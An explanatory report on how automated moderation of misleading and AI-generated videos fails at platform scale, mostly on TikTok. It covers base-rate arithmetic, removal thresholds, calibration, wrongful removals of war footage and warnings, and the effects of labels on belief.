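People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes don't have to disclose them, even if they share them on social media. A seller who regularly earns money from videos of a generated doctor praising herbal tea would have to disclose the deepfake, but a teenager who posts a generated flood as a prank would not. The company behind the generator would still have to mark the teenager's file, but if the mark is lost before the video reaches viewers, they may get no warning.

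The transparency rules apply whether or not the video's message is true. A news outlet that illustrates a real landslide with a realistic generated clip may have to disclose it, while old war footage with a false caption is outside the rules because nobody generated or manipulated it with AI. A platform that only hosts someone else's video is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made it, so its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, that act requires platforms to reduce the spread of illegal synthetic content. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

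### What viewers can infer from a label

When a video is correctly labeled as AI-generated, its pictures shouldn't be treated as a recording, but an event it reports, such as a landslide, may still have happened. Viewers will reject some true reports if they take the label to mean "false", and accept some false ones if they assume that unlabeled videos are authentic.

The fewer generated videos a platform catches, the less a missing label should reassure viewers. Suppose 10% of realistic news clips are generated, and a platform labels generated clips using only a detector with Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates. About 6.5% of the unlabeled clips would still be generated. With GPT-5.5's error rates, the figure would be 9.7%, so a missing label would be almost no evidence that a clip is real.

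Labels may also be missing from the clips that viewers are most likely to mistake for real. Liang and colleagues identified 633 generated clips that five reviewers in a row had taken for real. Gemini caught 34% of these, compared with about 50% of clips overall from the same mix of generators.

A platform can also mislabel authentic footage as AI-generated, which would seem to confirm doubts that viewers may already have. The reviewers judged 23% of real crisis clips to be AI-generated, even without a label. If the footage is a witness's only evidence of an attack, the label could discredit a true report even though the video stays online.

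The reviewers saw no labels, so their answers measure how well people recognise generated video, not how labels change what they believe. An experiment on labels would show different groups the same clip with a correct label, a wrong one or none, and ask separately whether a camera recorded it and whether the event happened. For the landslide report, a useful label would reduce the number of people who think a camera recorded the clip without changing the number who think the landslide happened.

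## How many mistakes does an accurate model make at platform scale?

A model can classify 99% of videos correctly and still be wrong about most of the videos it flags. Very few uploads are misleading, so even a low error rate on the rest can produce more wrongful flags than there are misleading videos to catch.

### The base-rate calculation

A hypothetical platform receives 100 million uploads a day, 0.5% of them misleading. Its model detects 90% of the misleading videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

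| | Misleading | Not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450,000 | 995,000 | 1,445,000 |
| Not flagged | 50,000 | 98,505,000 | 98,555,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 99,500,000 | 100,000,000 |

The model's accuracy is 99%, but its precision is only 31%: of the 1,445,000 videos it flags, 450,000 are misleading. If its developers cut the share of non-misleading videos it flags to 0.1% without lowering recall, wrongful flags would fall to 99,500 and precision would rise to 82%.

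With recall *r*, wrongful rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The same model therefore looks very different depending on how common misleading videos are:

| Base rate (%) | Precision, 1% wrongful rate (%) | Precision, 0.1% wrongful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 82 |
| 5 | 83 | 98 |
| 50, as in a balanced test set | 99 | 99.9 |

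Real detectors make more mistakes than this invented one. On FakeTT, FakeSV-VLM caught 85% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the real videos. If it performed the same way on a platform where 0.5% of videos were fake, its precision would fall from 83% to about 5%, and it would wrongly flag about 8.5 million videos a day.

### Limits from TikTok's own totals

TikTok is larger than the platform in the example. Its users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, or about 464 million a day, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok removed 188.3 million of them for violations of all kinds, 97.4% of those automatically.

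TikTok removed about 0.45% of uploads, so even if every removal had been a mistake, it would have wrongly removed less than 1% of its honest videos. A model that wrongly flags 1% of honest videos could be used to choose videos for review, but not to remove them at this scale.

The number of wrongful removals is harder to estimate. TikTok reinstated around 6.3 million videos after appeals that quarter, equal to 3.3% of the number it removed. The real error rate could be higher, because some uploaders don't appeal and some appeals fail when they should succeed.

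Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, including comments and advertisements. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. If the other 2.4% were wrong, the systems acted wrongly about 2.5 million times in six months. Neither set of figures separates misinformation from other violations or includes the videos that TikTok missed.

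### How common are misleading videos?

The 0.5% in the example is an assumption. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives a far higher figure for TikTok, 25%, but only among posts found by searching for the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The fact-checking organisation and its partners searched six platforms for these topics in October 2025 and drew 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, which professional fact-checkers labelled. The estimate for YouTube was 12%, covering long videos as well as Shorts.

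Several choices make these figures unsuitable as a base rate for all uploads:

- Half of the roughly 100 search terms per language were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam".
- The calculation leaves out irrelevant posts, including most entertainment, sport and satire.
- A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000.

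Weighting by views could raise or lower the estimate. On TikTok, accounts that repeatedly share misinformation get about twice as many interactions per post as credible accounts of the same size, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. But the credible accounts have more followers on average.

Even for the chosen topics, the uncertainty is larger than the published margin of 22.6% to 27.5%. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the project's first round, from spring 2025. When they counted only sampling error, TikTok's rate was between 17.9% and 22.6%. When they also repeatedly redrew the list of keywords at random and simulated the fact-checkers' mistakes, the range widened to between 14.8% and 26.9%. October's 25%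 lies inside that range, so the apparent rise from 20% may not be real, although some of the uncertainty cancels out if both rounds used the same keywords. The rate also varied by language, from 7.6% of the Polish TikTok sample to 43.1% of the French one.

The misinformation people see also depends on what they search for. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, classified 1,571 relevant results as possible misinformation. Searches framed around alternative medicine returned 84% of these results, and searches for medical information returned 11%.

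TikTok's removals give a much lower rate. Misinformation accounted for 1.6% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If the share was the same in the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed about three million videos for misinformation, or one upload in 14,000. That count leaves out false videos that TikTok missed, allowed or only demoted. If 0.5% of uploads were misleading, TikTok would be removing at most one in 70 of them.

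#### What a direct measurement would need

Fact-checkers would have to label a random sample of all uploads to measure the base rate. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) showed how to draw such a sample in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*. They worked out how TikTok numbers its posts, requested every possible number for selected periods in April 2024, and estimated that users had created 269 million posts in one day. They did not check whether the posts were true, and they could not retrieve posts that users or TikTok had since taken down.

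If fact-checkers labelled 10,000 random videos and found 50 misleading ones, the estimated base rate would be 0.5%, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. Labelling mistakes could distort the estimate far more. If the fact-checkers wrongly called 1% of honest videos misleading, a true rate of 0.5% would look like 1.5%. Similarly, Meta's estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributes to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

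### Recall along a cascade

In a cascade, a large model judges only what a small model passes on, so the recall of the two stages multiplies. If the small model passes on 95% of misleading videos and the large one catches 90% of those it receives, the whole system catches:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

In the example, the system would miss 72,500 misleading videos a day instead of 50,000. This calculation assumes that the 90% is the large model's recall on the videos that the small model sends to it. Its recall on all misleading videos could be different, because those that the small model misses may also be unusually hard for the large one.

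In return, the cascade can raise precision. Suppose the small model passes on 2.5% of traffic, as TikTok's router does. The large model then receives 2.5 million videos, of which 475,000 (19%) are misleading, compared with 0.5% of all uploads. If it wrongly flags 4% of the honest videos, or 81,000, its precision is 84%. It would wrongly flag nearly four million if it checked all uploads with the same error rates.

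The scores that Wang and colleagues report for TikTok's cascade leave out violations the router missed, so they cover only the second stage. ByteDance has published the recall of an earlier stage, the risk filter, in its newer system. In a simulation covering all violations, Yang and colleagues found that the filter had 78.2% recall at a threshold that gave 65% precision. If the live filter used that threshold, and a second stage caught 90% of the violations passed to it, the whole system would catch about 70% of violations.

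### When is removal worth the risk?

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a video is misleading, C_wrong the cost of removing a video that did not deserve it, and C_missed the cost of leaving a misleading one untouched. Removing the video has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, and leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × C_missed. Removal is the better choice when:

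(1 − *p*) × C_wrong < *p* × C_missed

which rearranges to:

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a wrongful removal is four times as costly as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

Under that judgement, the model in the base-rate example would do more harm than good. If each miss counts as 1 point of harm and each wrongful removal as 4, removing everything the model flags would cause 4.03 million points of harm a day, compared with 500,000 for removing nothing. If the wrongful removal rate were 0.1%, the total would be 448,000, only slightly better than removing nothing.

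A milder action lowers the threshold because a mistake does less damage. If a wrongful label does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the platform should label a video when *p* exceeds 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. This assumes that a label prevents all the harm of a misleading video. If it prevents only half, the harm averted is 0.5, which replaces C_missed in the formula and raises the threshold to 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%.

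Having labels available also raises the threshold for removal, because the alternative is no longer to do nothing. With these invented costs, the best action is:

| Probability that the video is misleading | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Leave it alone |
| 33% to 88% | Label it |
| Above 88% | Remove it |

The seriousness of each kind of mistake is a value judgement, and it differs between claims. For a video promoting a fake cure that could kill, a platform might consider a miss ten times as bad as a wrongful removal, which would lower the removal threshold to 9%. With a single threshold for all misinformation, the platform would treat that video like one making a false claim about the common cold.

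### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the videos it scores at 0.80 are misleading. If human reviewers find that only 60% are, the platform can convert that score to 0.60 before applying the threshold.

This correction can fail when the topic changes, for two reasons. One is that the base rate changes. The French and Polish TikTok samples can illustrate the size of the effect, since a move between topics works in the same way as one between languages. Suppose a model is calibrated on a topic where 43.1% of videos are misleading, and the platform then uses it on one where the rate is 7.6%. If misleading and honest videos otherwise produce the same scores as before, the odds change in proportion to the odds of the base rates:

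new odds = 0.80/0.20 × (0.076/0.924) / (0.431/0.569) ≈ 0.43

Odds of 0.43 correspond to a probability of 30%. A video with a score of 0.80 would just reach the threshold for removal, even though it is probably not misleading. The platform can correct the score if it knows the new base rate.

The other reason is that the same clues may mean different things in different contexts, as logos do in political news and health advertising. Adjusting the base rate doesn't fix this. The platform needs new labelled examples, which are scarce in the first hours of an event. Until then, it could send high-scoring videos to human moderators instead of removing them automatically.

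Good calibration on average can hide both problems. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability of being misleading to each of 100 health videos and 100 political videos. If 95 of the health videos and 65 of the political ones are misleading, the model looks perfectly calibrated over all 200. But if the platform's threshold for removal is 80%, it should not remove the political videos, because only 65% of them are misleading.

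### Counting videos or views

ByteDance weights its leakage figure by views. This weighting suits missed videos better than wrongful actions, because a wrongful action affects the uploader even when the video has few viewers.

Suppose a platform replaces its moderation system and compares the wrongful removals, using the views that each video would have received:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
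| Wrongly removed, 1 million expected views each | 10 | 2 |
| Wrongly removed, 100 expected views each | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total videos | 1,010 | 10,002 |
| Total expected views | 10.1 million | 3 million |

The view-weighted error falls by 70%, while the number of wrongly removed videos rises almost tenfold. The platform also has to guess how many views a video will get. According to allAfrica, TikTok removed 92.7% of violating videos within 24 hours of posting, so most were removed before it was clear how popular they would become.

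TikTok posts typically reach small audiences. Steel and colleagues found an average of about 2,200 views per post across the day, but the most common number was around 100. Countries of the global south produced 81% of posts, which averaged 1,500 views each and received roughly 55% of all views. A view-weighted measure therefore gives less weight to mistakes on these posts than a simple count would. Reporting both measures by country and language would show whether a system protects popular accounts at the expense of everyone else.

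### The same mistake a thousand times

The total number of mistakes also doesn't show how they cluster. If 1,000 people upload copies of a video in which a doctor warns against using herbal tea to treat diabetes, a different moderator might review each copy. If each moderator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly removing the video, they will remove about 50 copies, and almost certainly between 25 and 75.

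If a single model misclassifies the doctor as a seller, it will do so on every identical copy and remove all 1,000. Its error rate across many different videos can still be 5%, but the errors are correlated because it removes every copy of a few honest videos and leaves the rest up.

Repeating the check does not help much either. If the same model checks a video three times and gives the same answer each time, the error rate stays near 5%. A majority vote of three moderators, each with a 5% error rate, would be wrong only 0.7% of the time if their errors were independent. A second model helps only where its mistakes differ from the first model's, and two models that learned from the same past decisions may make many of the same mistakes.

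In practice, the errors of human moderators and models differ less sharply. Moderators follow the same guidelines and can share the same misunderstanding, while a crop or a new caption may change a model's score enough to keep some copies of a video from being wrongly removed. Repeated errors are also easier to correct if a platform groups near-identical videos, because it can restore all of them after finding one mistake.

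Copies can distort the measurement of precision too. If a platform checks 1,000 flagged videos and 400 are copies of one clip, it has tested the model on at most 601 different videos. The decision on that clip is counted 400 times, which would make the model look better than it is if the decision was correct and much worse if it was wrong.

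## What do the mistakes do to public information?

Misleading videos that a platform misses can collect millions of views, sometimes long after fact-checkers have rejected their claims. Wrongful removals take away news reports, footage of attacks and warnings about real dangers. Both kinds of mistake can also change how people judge other videos. Researchers have counted views of missed videos and run experiments on belief, but their evidence on wrongful removals is mostly individual cases.

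### Reported and left alone

Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* (October 2026) describes a joint investigation with the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. The two groups searched both platforms for terms common in climate misinformation and reported more than 300 videos in French and Spanish.

| Step | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model flagged videos as likely to break the rules | 331 | 894 |
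| Fact-checkers reviewed the most-viewed ones, confirmed violations and reported them | 87 | 82 |
| They reported more videos from known repeat offenders | 87 | 81 |
| Total reported | 174 | 163 |

YouTube does not prohibit climate misinformation, but since 2021 it has not allowed ads on videos that contradict the scientific consensus on climate change. The investigators therefore reported only YouTube videos that were earning money. YouTube answered none of the reports. Using ad detection and other tools, the investigators found signs that fewer than 5% of the videos, or about eight at most, had lost their ads within 72 hours. An earlier test, Maldita.es' *YouTube Lies* (2026), covered videos from 20 channels with over 21 million subscribers in total. All of them kept earning money after the organisation reported them, and YouTube did not reply then either.

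TikTok prohibits videos that deny climate change or misrepresent its causes. It restricted only a small minority of the 174 videos reported, mostly by demoting them under its rule on conspiracy theories. The investigators appealed 147 times, and TikTok changed none of its decisions. If each appeal concerned a different video that TikTok had left alone, it restricted at most 27. It also left up videos about "chemtrails" whose claims were nearly identical to those in videos it had demoted.

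The investigation tests how platforms respond to reports, so it can't show how accurate their models are. The sample contains only videos that were still online and leaves out any that automated systems had already caught. An outsider also can't tell whether a model or a person assessed the reports, or whether TikTok thought a claim was true, harmless or not covered by its rules.

A platform can also fail to act after its software has detected a problem. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated protest video that about 100,000 people viewed. Meta's systems flagged it as possible misinformation, reduced its visibility outside the United States and queued it for fact-checkers, who never reached it because there were too many posts.

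In another case, Meta did assess the video. It showed AI-generated damage to buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, with the words "Live now", and drew more than 700,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. Independent fact-checkers had found that what appeared to be the same video was AI-generated, but Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) says the company found no violation of its misinformation policy. A more accurate detector might not have changed the outcome in either case.

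### Views before removal, and views without it

In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed 218,163 videos posted in the EU for violating its misinformation policy, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report. It removed 82% of them before anyone had watched them. Even so, people in the EU viewed misinformation 459 million times before TikTok removed it.

Those views came from the remaining 18%, or about 39,000 videos, an average of nearly 12,000 views each. The average is rough because TikTok counts videos by where they were posted and views by where the viewer was, but it is still several times the 2,200 views that Steel and colleagues found for an average TikTok post. Many people can therefore still see misinformation even when most misleading videos are removed before anyone sees them, because the ones that get through can be popular.

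TikTok also says that misinformation it identified and removed accounted for fewer than one in 10,000 views in the European Economic Area in the first half of 2025. That figure excludes misinformation that TikTok missed and videos that it left up but kept out of the For You feed. It restricted 298,007 videos in this way in the EU in the second half of 2025.

Maldita.es' *Truth be dammed* (2025) looks at videos about the floods that killed 237 people in and around Valencia in October 2024. The researchers collected videos posted in the following month that were still online about ten months later. They used keywords to find those likely to mention known false claims, such as that somebody had manipulated the weather. Fact-checkers then compared 500 videos per platform with claims that Maldita.es had already debunked.

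The study estimates that misleading videos had received at least 13 million views on YouTube and 8.3 million on TikTok. Fewer than one in four of the YouTube videos carried any warning, and none of the TikTok videos did. The YouTube figures include long videos.

Maldita.es concludes that the platforms' recommendation systems must have amplified these videos, but its evidence is indirect. The misleading YouTube videos averaged 21,250 views, almost four times the YouTube average, but videos about a major disaster probably attract more viewers than ordinary uploads whether or not they are true. TikTok offers a fairer comparison, with other flood videos. People there shared videos about the false claims 85% more than flood videos in general. However, some of the videos about the claims questioned them, so some of the extra sharing may have spread corrections.

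#### How much a delay matters

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long illegal content, rather than misinformation, stayed online before removal. It used about 510,000 moderation records from five platforms in 2024. Typical delays ranged from several days to weeks.

The team describes the removals with a survival curve. If the average delay is τ, the share of posts still online after time *t* is:

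e^(−*t*/τ)

With an average removal delay of two days, 61% of the posts would still be online after one day and 37% after two. The researchers then simulated how posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. Removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw illegal posts, but removal after a couple of weeks made almost no difference because the posts had already spread.

In the simulation, posts spread from accounts to their followers. TikTok's feed can show a video to strangers straight away, so removal might need to happen sooner to be useful. But the feed may also bring back an old clip weeks later, so a late removal could still prevent some views.

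### From a view to a belief

A view count includes people who scroll past and people who recognise the claim as false. To find out whether misinformation changes minds, researchers have to compare people who have seen it with similar people who have not.

In September 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues tested how misinformation affected people's willingness to accept a Covid-19 vaccine, with about 4,000 participants in Britain and 4,000 in the United States. Most participants saw misinformation from social media and the rest saw factual posts. Compared with the factual posts, the misinformation lowered the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points in both countries. The experiment measured intentions immediately after people saw the posts, before vaccines were widely available. It did not track whether participants were later vaccinated, and it did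 not test a feed of short videos.

There is less evidence on how short videos affect belief. In *The DANA Floods in Valencia on TikTok*, first-year university students watched some of 36 videos that the researchers had flagged as misinformation. The students had trouble telling facts, opinions and misinformation apart, and working out whether a video came from a private user, an influencer or a news outlet. This suggests that a warning could have helped them, but the study did not measure whether the videos changed what they believed.

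In experiments, people who watch a debunking video after a misleading one believe the false claim less than people who watch only the misleading one. A moderation system that removes debunking videos by mistake can therefore leave more people believing the claim, even if it judges every misleading video correctly.

### What wrongful removals take away

Corrections and warnings risk being removed by mistake because they often contain the same words and pictures as the material they oppose. TikTok, for example, took down a video on avoiding misinformation by the charity Full Fact, and told the charity that automated systems had identified the supposed violation. In April 2026, after Full Fact had written about the case, TikTok restored the video and acknowledged a moderation error.

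Illingworth (2026), in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, describes a similar experience. On 15 September, he posted a TikTok video warning about a trend in which people shared sinister clips of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools. Some of the clips were AI-generated and some contained threats. TikTok removed his video for breaking its rules. He thinks the system recognised the threats but failed to distinguish a warning from a threat. This is a guess, because he does not know whether a person reviewed the video.

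TikTok restored the video a couple of hours after he appealed. He writes that it had lost its momentum by then. A platform would record this as a corrected mistake, although many people who might have seen the warning never did.

Journalists who cover extremism face the same problem. In *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News*, the American site Talking Points Memo reports that TikTok removed a video by its reporter Hunter Walker about the football career of Benito Mussolini's great-grandson and his far-right fans. TikTok said that the video promoted violent and hateful organisations, and rejected an appeal. It restored the video shortly after Walker sent questions to its press office, an option that most users don't have. Walker infers from the speed of the removal that AI made the decision. 404 Media reports that TikTok also deleted the outlet's news video about the *Guardian* removing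 Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America" from its website.

TikTok is not known to have cited its misinformation policy in any of these four cases. The cases show that moderation can remove useful information, but not how often a misinformation detector labels a true video as false.

#### Evidence of war

A wrongful removal can do lasting harm if nobody else has a copy of the footage. In a 2023 BBC test recorded in the AI Incident Database, reporters used new accounts to upload four videos of attacks on Ukrainian civilians. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube age-restricted the same three and removed them ten minutes later. The reporters appealed, saying the videos contained evidence of war crimes, but the appeal failed.

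The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves human rights footage, has tried to measure such losses. Each month, its software checks whether the posts it has saved are still online. In 2020, the share missing from YouTube rose from 13% to 20%, Sight Magazine reported. The rise came after platforms sent staff home because of the pandemic and relied more on automation, which YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had warned could lead to wrongful removals, according to The Star's *‘Lost memories’* (2020). The software does not identify who took a video down, so the count may include deletions by uploaders. Still, many removals were mistakes, or at least reversible. TRT World reports that the group has helped restore more than 650,000 YouTube videos removed since 2017.

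These systems predate today's vision-language models and looked for violence and extremism, not false claims. A newer model may be better at recognising that a witness is documenting an attack. Moderators also have good reasons to remove some of this footage. In *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020), Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should take down incitement, but argues that they should archive it for investigators. An archive would preserve evidence for courts, but it wouldn't help people who need to know today which hospital is under attack.

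#### A threshold that Meta lowered

According to *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a decision by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed to remove violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The company knew this would catch more violations and accepted that it would also remove more permitted posts.

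In November, the software removed an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital. When the uploader appealed, software also rejected the appeal automatically because the classifier's confidence score was high.

After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. It added that the post should have stayed up with a warning screen either way, because the uploader wanted to raise awareness. Meta restored the video but kept it out of recommendations. The Board objected to that restriction as well, because journalists had limited access to Gaza and the public had a strong interest in seeing the footage.

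### Videos that nobody posts

A wrongful removal may also discourage the uploader from covering the subject again. After TikTok rejected its appeal, the charity Full Fact asked whether it could no longer make videos about any conflict. TikTok also put a strike on its account, and lifted it only after the charity completed a quiz about the rules.

Even a low error rate can give people who cover a risky subject a strong reason to stop. Suppose that TikTok wrongly removes 2% of honest videos about a war, and that a reporter posts 50 of them within 90 days, the time it takes for a strike to expire. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful removal is:

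1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The system judges 98% of honest war videos correctly, so somebody who posts only one has a 2% chance of receiving a strike by mistake. The reporter has a 64% chance. The people who cover the subject most often, and who may know it best, would therefore be the most likely to censor themselves.

Opponents may also try to exploit the system. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* summarises a March 2026 media report alleging that organised groups mass-report Ethiopian creators to trigger automatic removals. TikTok replied that it acts on violations, not the number of reports, and that the article has only anecdotal evidence of mass-reporting services. TikTok has not published data that would let outsiders check either account.

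None of this measures how many videos people have decided not to post. A platform could estimate that number by comparing creators whose videos scored just above the removal threshold with creators whose videos scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so if the creators who lost a video later posted less about the same subject than the other group, the removal was probably the reason.

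### Who bears the mistakes

TikTok's figures for all violations suggest, but don't prove, that wrongful removals are more common in some countries than others. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Illingworth, TikTok restored 316,414 of the 3.2 million videos it had removed in the UK, or 9.9%. Worldwide, it restored 8.8 million of 184 million, or 4.8%. The UK rate may be higher because TikTok makes more mistakes there, or because British users appeal more often or succeed more often when they do.

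The way TikTok calculates precision can hide such differences. In its EU figures for the first half of 2026, it counts an automated action as correct unless somebody successfully appeals against it. People appealed against about 5% of TikTok's removals and restrictions, and TikTok reversed 51% of those:

0.05 × 0.51 ≈ 0.026

About 2.6% of decisions were overturned, close to the 3% error rate implied by TikTok's reported precision of 97%. If speakers of one language never appealed, the same method of counting overturned decisions would give a precision of 100% for their videos, however many TikTok had wrongly removed.

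Missed videos are also spread unevenly. TikTok removed 89% of the misinformation it found in Spain before anyone saw it, but only 59% in Lithuania. These percentages leave out misleading videos that it never found. Speech recognition is one technical reason to expect differences between languages. Ye and colleagues reported that TikTok's audio model made frequent errors in Arabic, though a transcription error doesn't always change the verdict.

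A proper comparison would need random samples of both removed videos and videos left online in each language. Fluent reviewers would have to label them without knowing what the platform decided. Comparing social groups would also require a way to identify who is affected without collecting sensitive information about every uploader. TikTok doesn't publish such a comparison.

### What a missing label seems to say

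When some false items carry warnings, people may assume that the others have passed a check. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, 1,568 people in an online study decided which news headlines they would consider sharing:

| False headlines | Would consider sharing (%) |
|---|---|
| No headline in the experiment had a warning | 29.8 |
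| This headline had a warning | 16.1 |
| Other false headlines had warnings, but this one didn't | 36.2 |

The warnings reduced sharing of the headlines that carried them by 13.7 percentage points and increased sharing of the others by 6.4. Whether the labels help overall depends on how many false items receive one. If *s* is that share, labels reduce total sharing of false items when:

16.1*s* + 36.2(1 − *s*) < 29.8

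This gives *s* > 0.32, so with these numbers a platform that labelled half of its misleading videos would reduce sharing, but one that labelled a fifth would increase it. The calculation probably exaggerates the danger of labelling very few videos, because viewers who rarely see a warning have little reason to notice that one is missing. The experiment also used headlines, which people may judge differently from videos.

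The threshold can still be compared with what platforms do. An earlier Science Feedback study found information panels on 37% of 940 YouTube videos containing fact-checked misinformation. Science Feedback notes that these panels are generic and also appear beside credible videos, so neither a panel nor its absence is much evidence of whether a video is true. TikTok applied its more specific "unverified content" label to only 9,115 videos in the EU in the second half of 2025. Of the people who saw a warning when they tried to share one of these videos, 31% decided not to. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have decided against sharing without the warning.

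When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared. Doing the same on a platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day would require checking many accurate videos. It would take less work to tell viewers that nobody has checked most of what they see.

### Real footage that people call fake

The man who filmed the Ukrainian footage in the BBC test said Russians were calling images of attacks on civilians fake. His videos were partly a response to that claim, so when the platforms removed them, they also removed his evidence against it.

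The "liar's dividend" is the advantage some people gain from public doubt about what is real, and it may grow as realistic AI video becomes common. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true story about a scandal as misinformation gained support when participants had read the story as text, but the tactic mostly failed when participants had seen the scandal on video.

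The experiments took place from 2020 to 2022, when convincing AI video was much rarer, so footage may no longer give the same protection against denial. Liang and colleagues found that people already mistake some real crisis clips for AI-generated ones. Wrongly removing such a clip would make it even easier to deny.

Mistakes can also damage trust in the platform, especially when it doesn't explain them. Walker connects TikTok's removals to its new American owners, who include Oracle, whose leader supports President Donald Trump. The College Fix, a conservative site, says TikTok removed its tribute to the murdered activist Charlie Kirk without giving details and rejected its appeal. So people with opposing politics have similar complaints about TikTok.

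A system that reacts to violent or extremist subjects could make both mistakes without any political intent, but the uploaders can't rule out bias. The New Arab's *TikTok 'bans' Gaza journalist Bisan Owda account with 1.4 million followers* shows how an official explanation can conflict with a public accusation. TikTok said it had temporarily restricted the account because of a possible impersonation risk and had since reinstated it. These cases show suspicion among the people affected, but not how much the wider public's trust has fallen or whether better explanations would restore it.

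### Which mistake does more harm?

Those who worry most about missed videos rely on view counts and on experiments such as the one on vaccines. Science Feedback and Maldita.es have shown that false claims can stay online, reach millions of people and earn money after fact-checkers report them. They haven't shown how many of those viewers changed their minds, or what would have happened if the platforms had acted.

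Critics of over-removal cite documented cases and the value of what was lost. The Oversight Board argues that safety concerns do not justify erring towards removing footage that documents possible war crimes. Some broader figures are available, but they cover comments rather than videos. Truong and colleagues use data from the Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments were legal. These percentages are not rates of wrongful removal, because a legal comment can still break a platform's rules and some commenters may have deleted their own comments.

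A third group argues that the problem is smaller than the public debate suggests, because most people see little misinformation. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) studied more than 16,000 American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. TikTok's figure of one view in 10,000 also suggests that exposure is low, although it covers only misinformation that the company caught. However, a feed that recommends videos from strangers may spread false claims more widely than a network in which people choose whom to follow.

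Misleading content can do harm even when few people see outright falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) combined experiments on vaccination intentions with data on links that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 0.3% of the views of vaccine-related links. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories, many of them accurate but misleading, had an estimated 46 times as much effect on vaccination intentions as the flagged links, mainly because far more people saw them. One widely viewed example was a news report about a healthy doctor who had died after a vaccination.

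This result gives some support to all three groups. Few people saw the flagged falsehoods, as the third group would expect, yet the total effect of misleading content was large. Removing more of it would have meant removing accurate news reports, as critics of over-removal fear. A platform could instead leave such a report online and add the missing context, such as how often unvaccinated people of that age die.

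Quick removal is easier to justify when a video tells people with diabetes to stop taking insulin, because a day's delay could kill someone, while an honest uploader whose video TikTok removes by mistake can post it again. If a video is the only recording of an attack, the harm from wrongly removing it may be irreversible, and a warning screen does much less damage.

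## Who can find and correct the mistakes?

Moderators, uploaders, outside dispute bodies, regulators, researchers and other users can all correct a platform's mistakes, but each group finds only some of them. An uploader will contest a wrongful removal but has no reason to report a misleading video that the platform missed. TikTok says about 97% of its automated decisions in the EU are correct, but its appeal figures suggest that at least a fifth of its removals for misinformation are mistakes.

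### Fewer moderators

TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company also announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. TikTok said at the time that it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using better technology. It has also argued that automation spares people from viewing distressing material.

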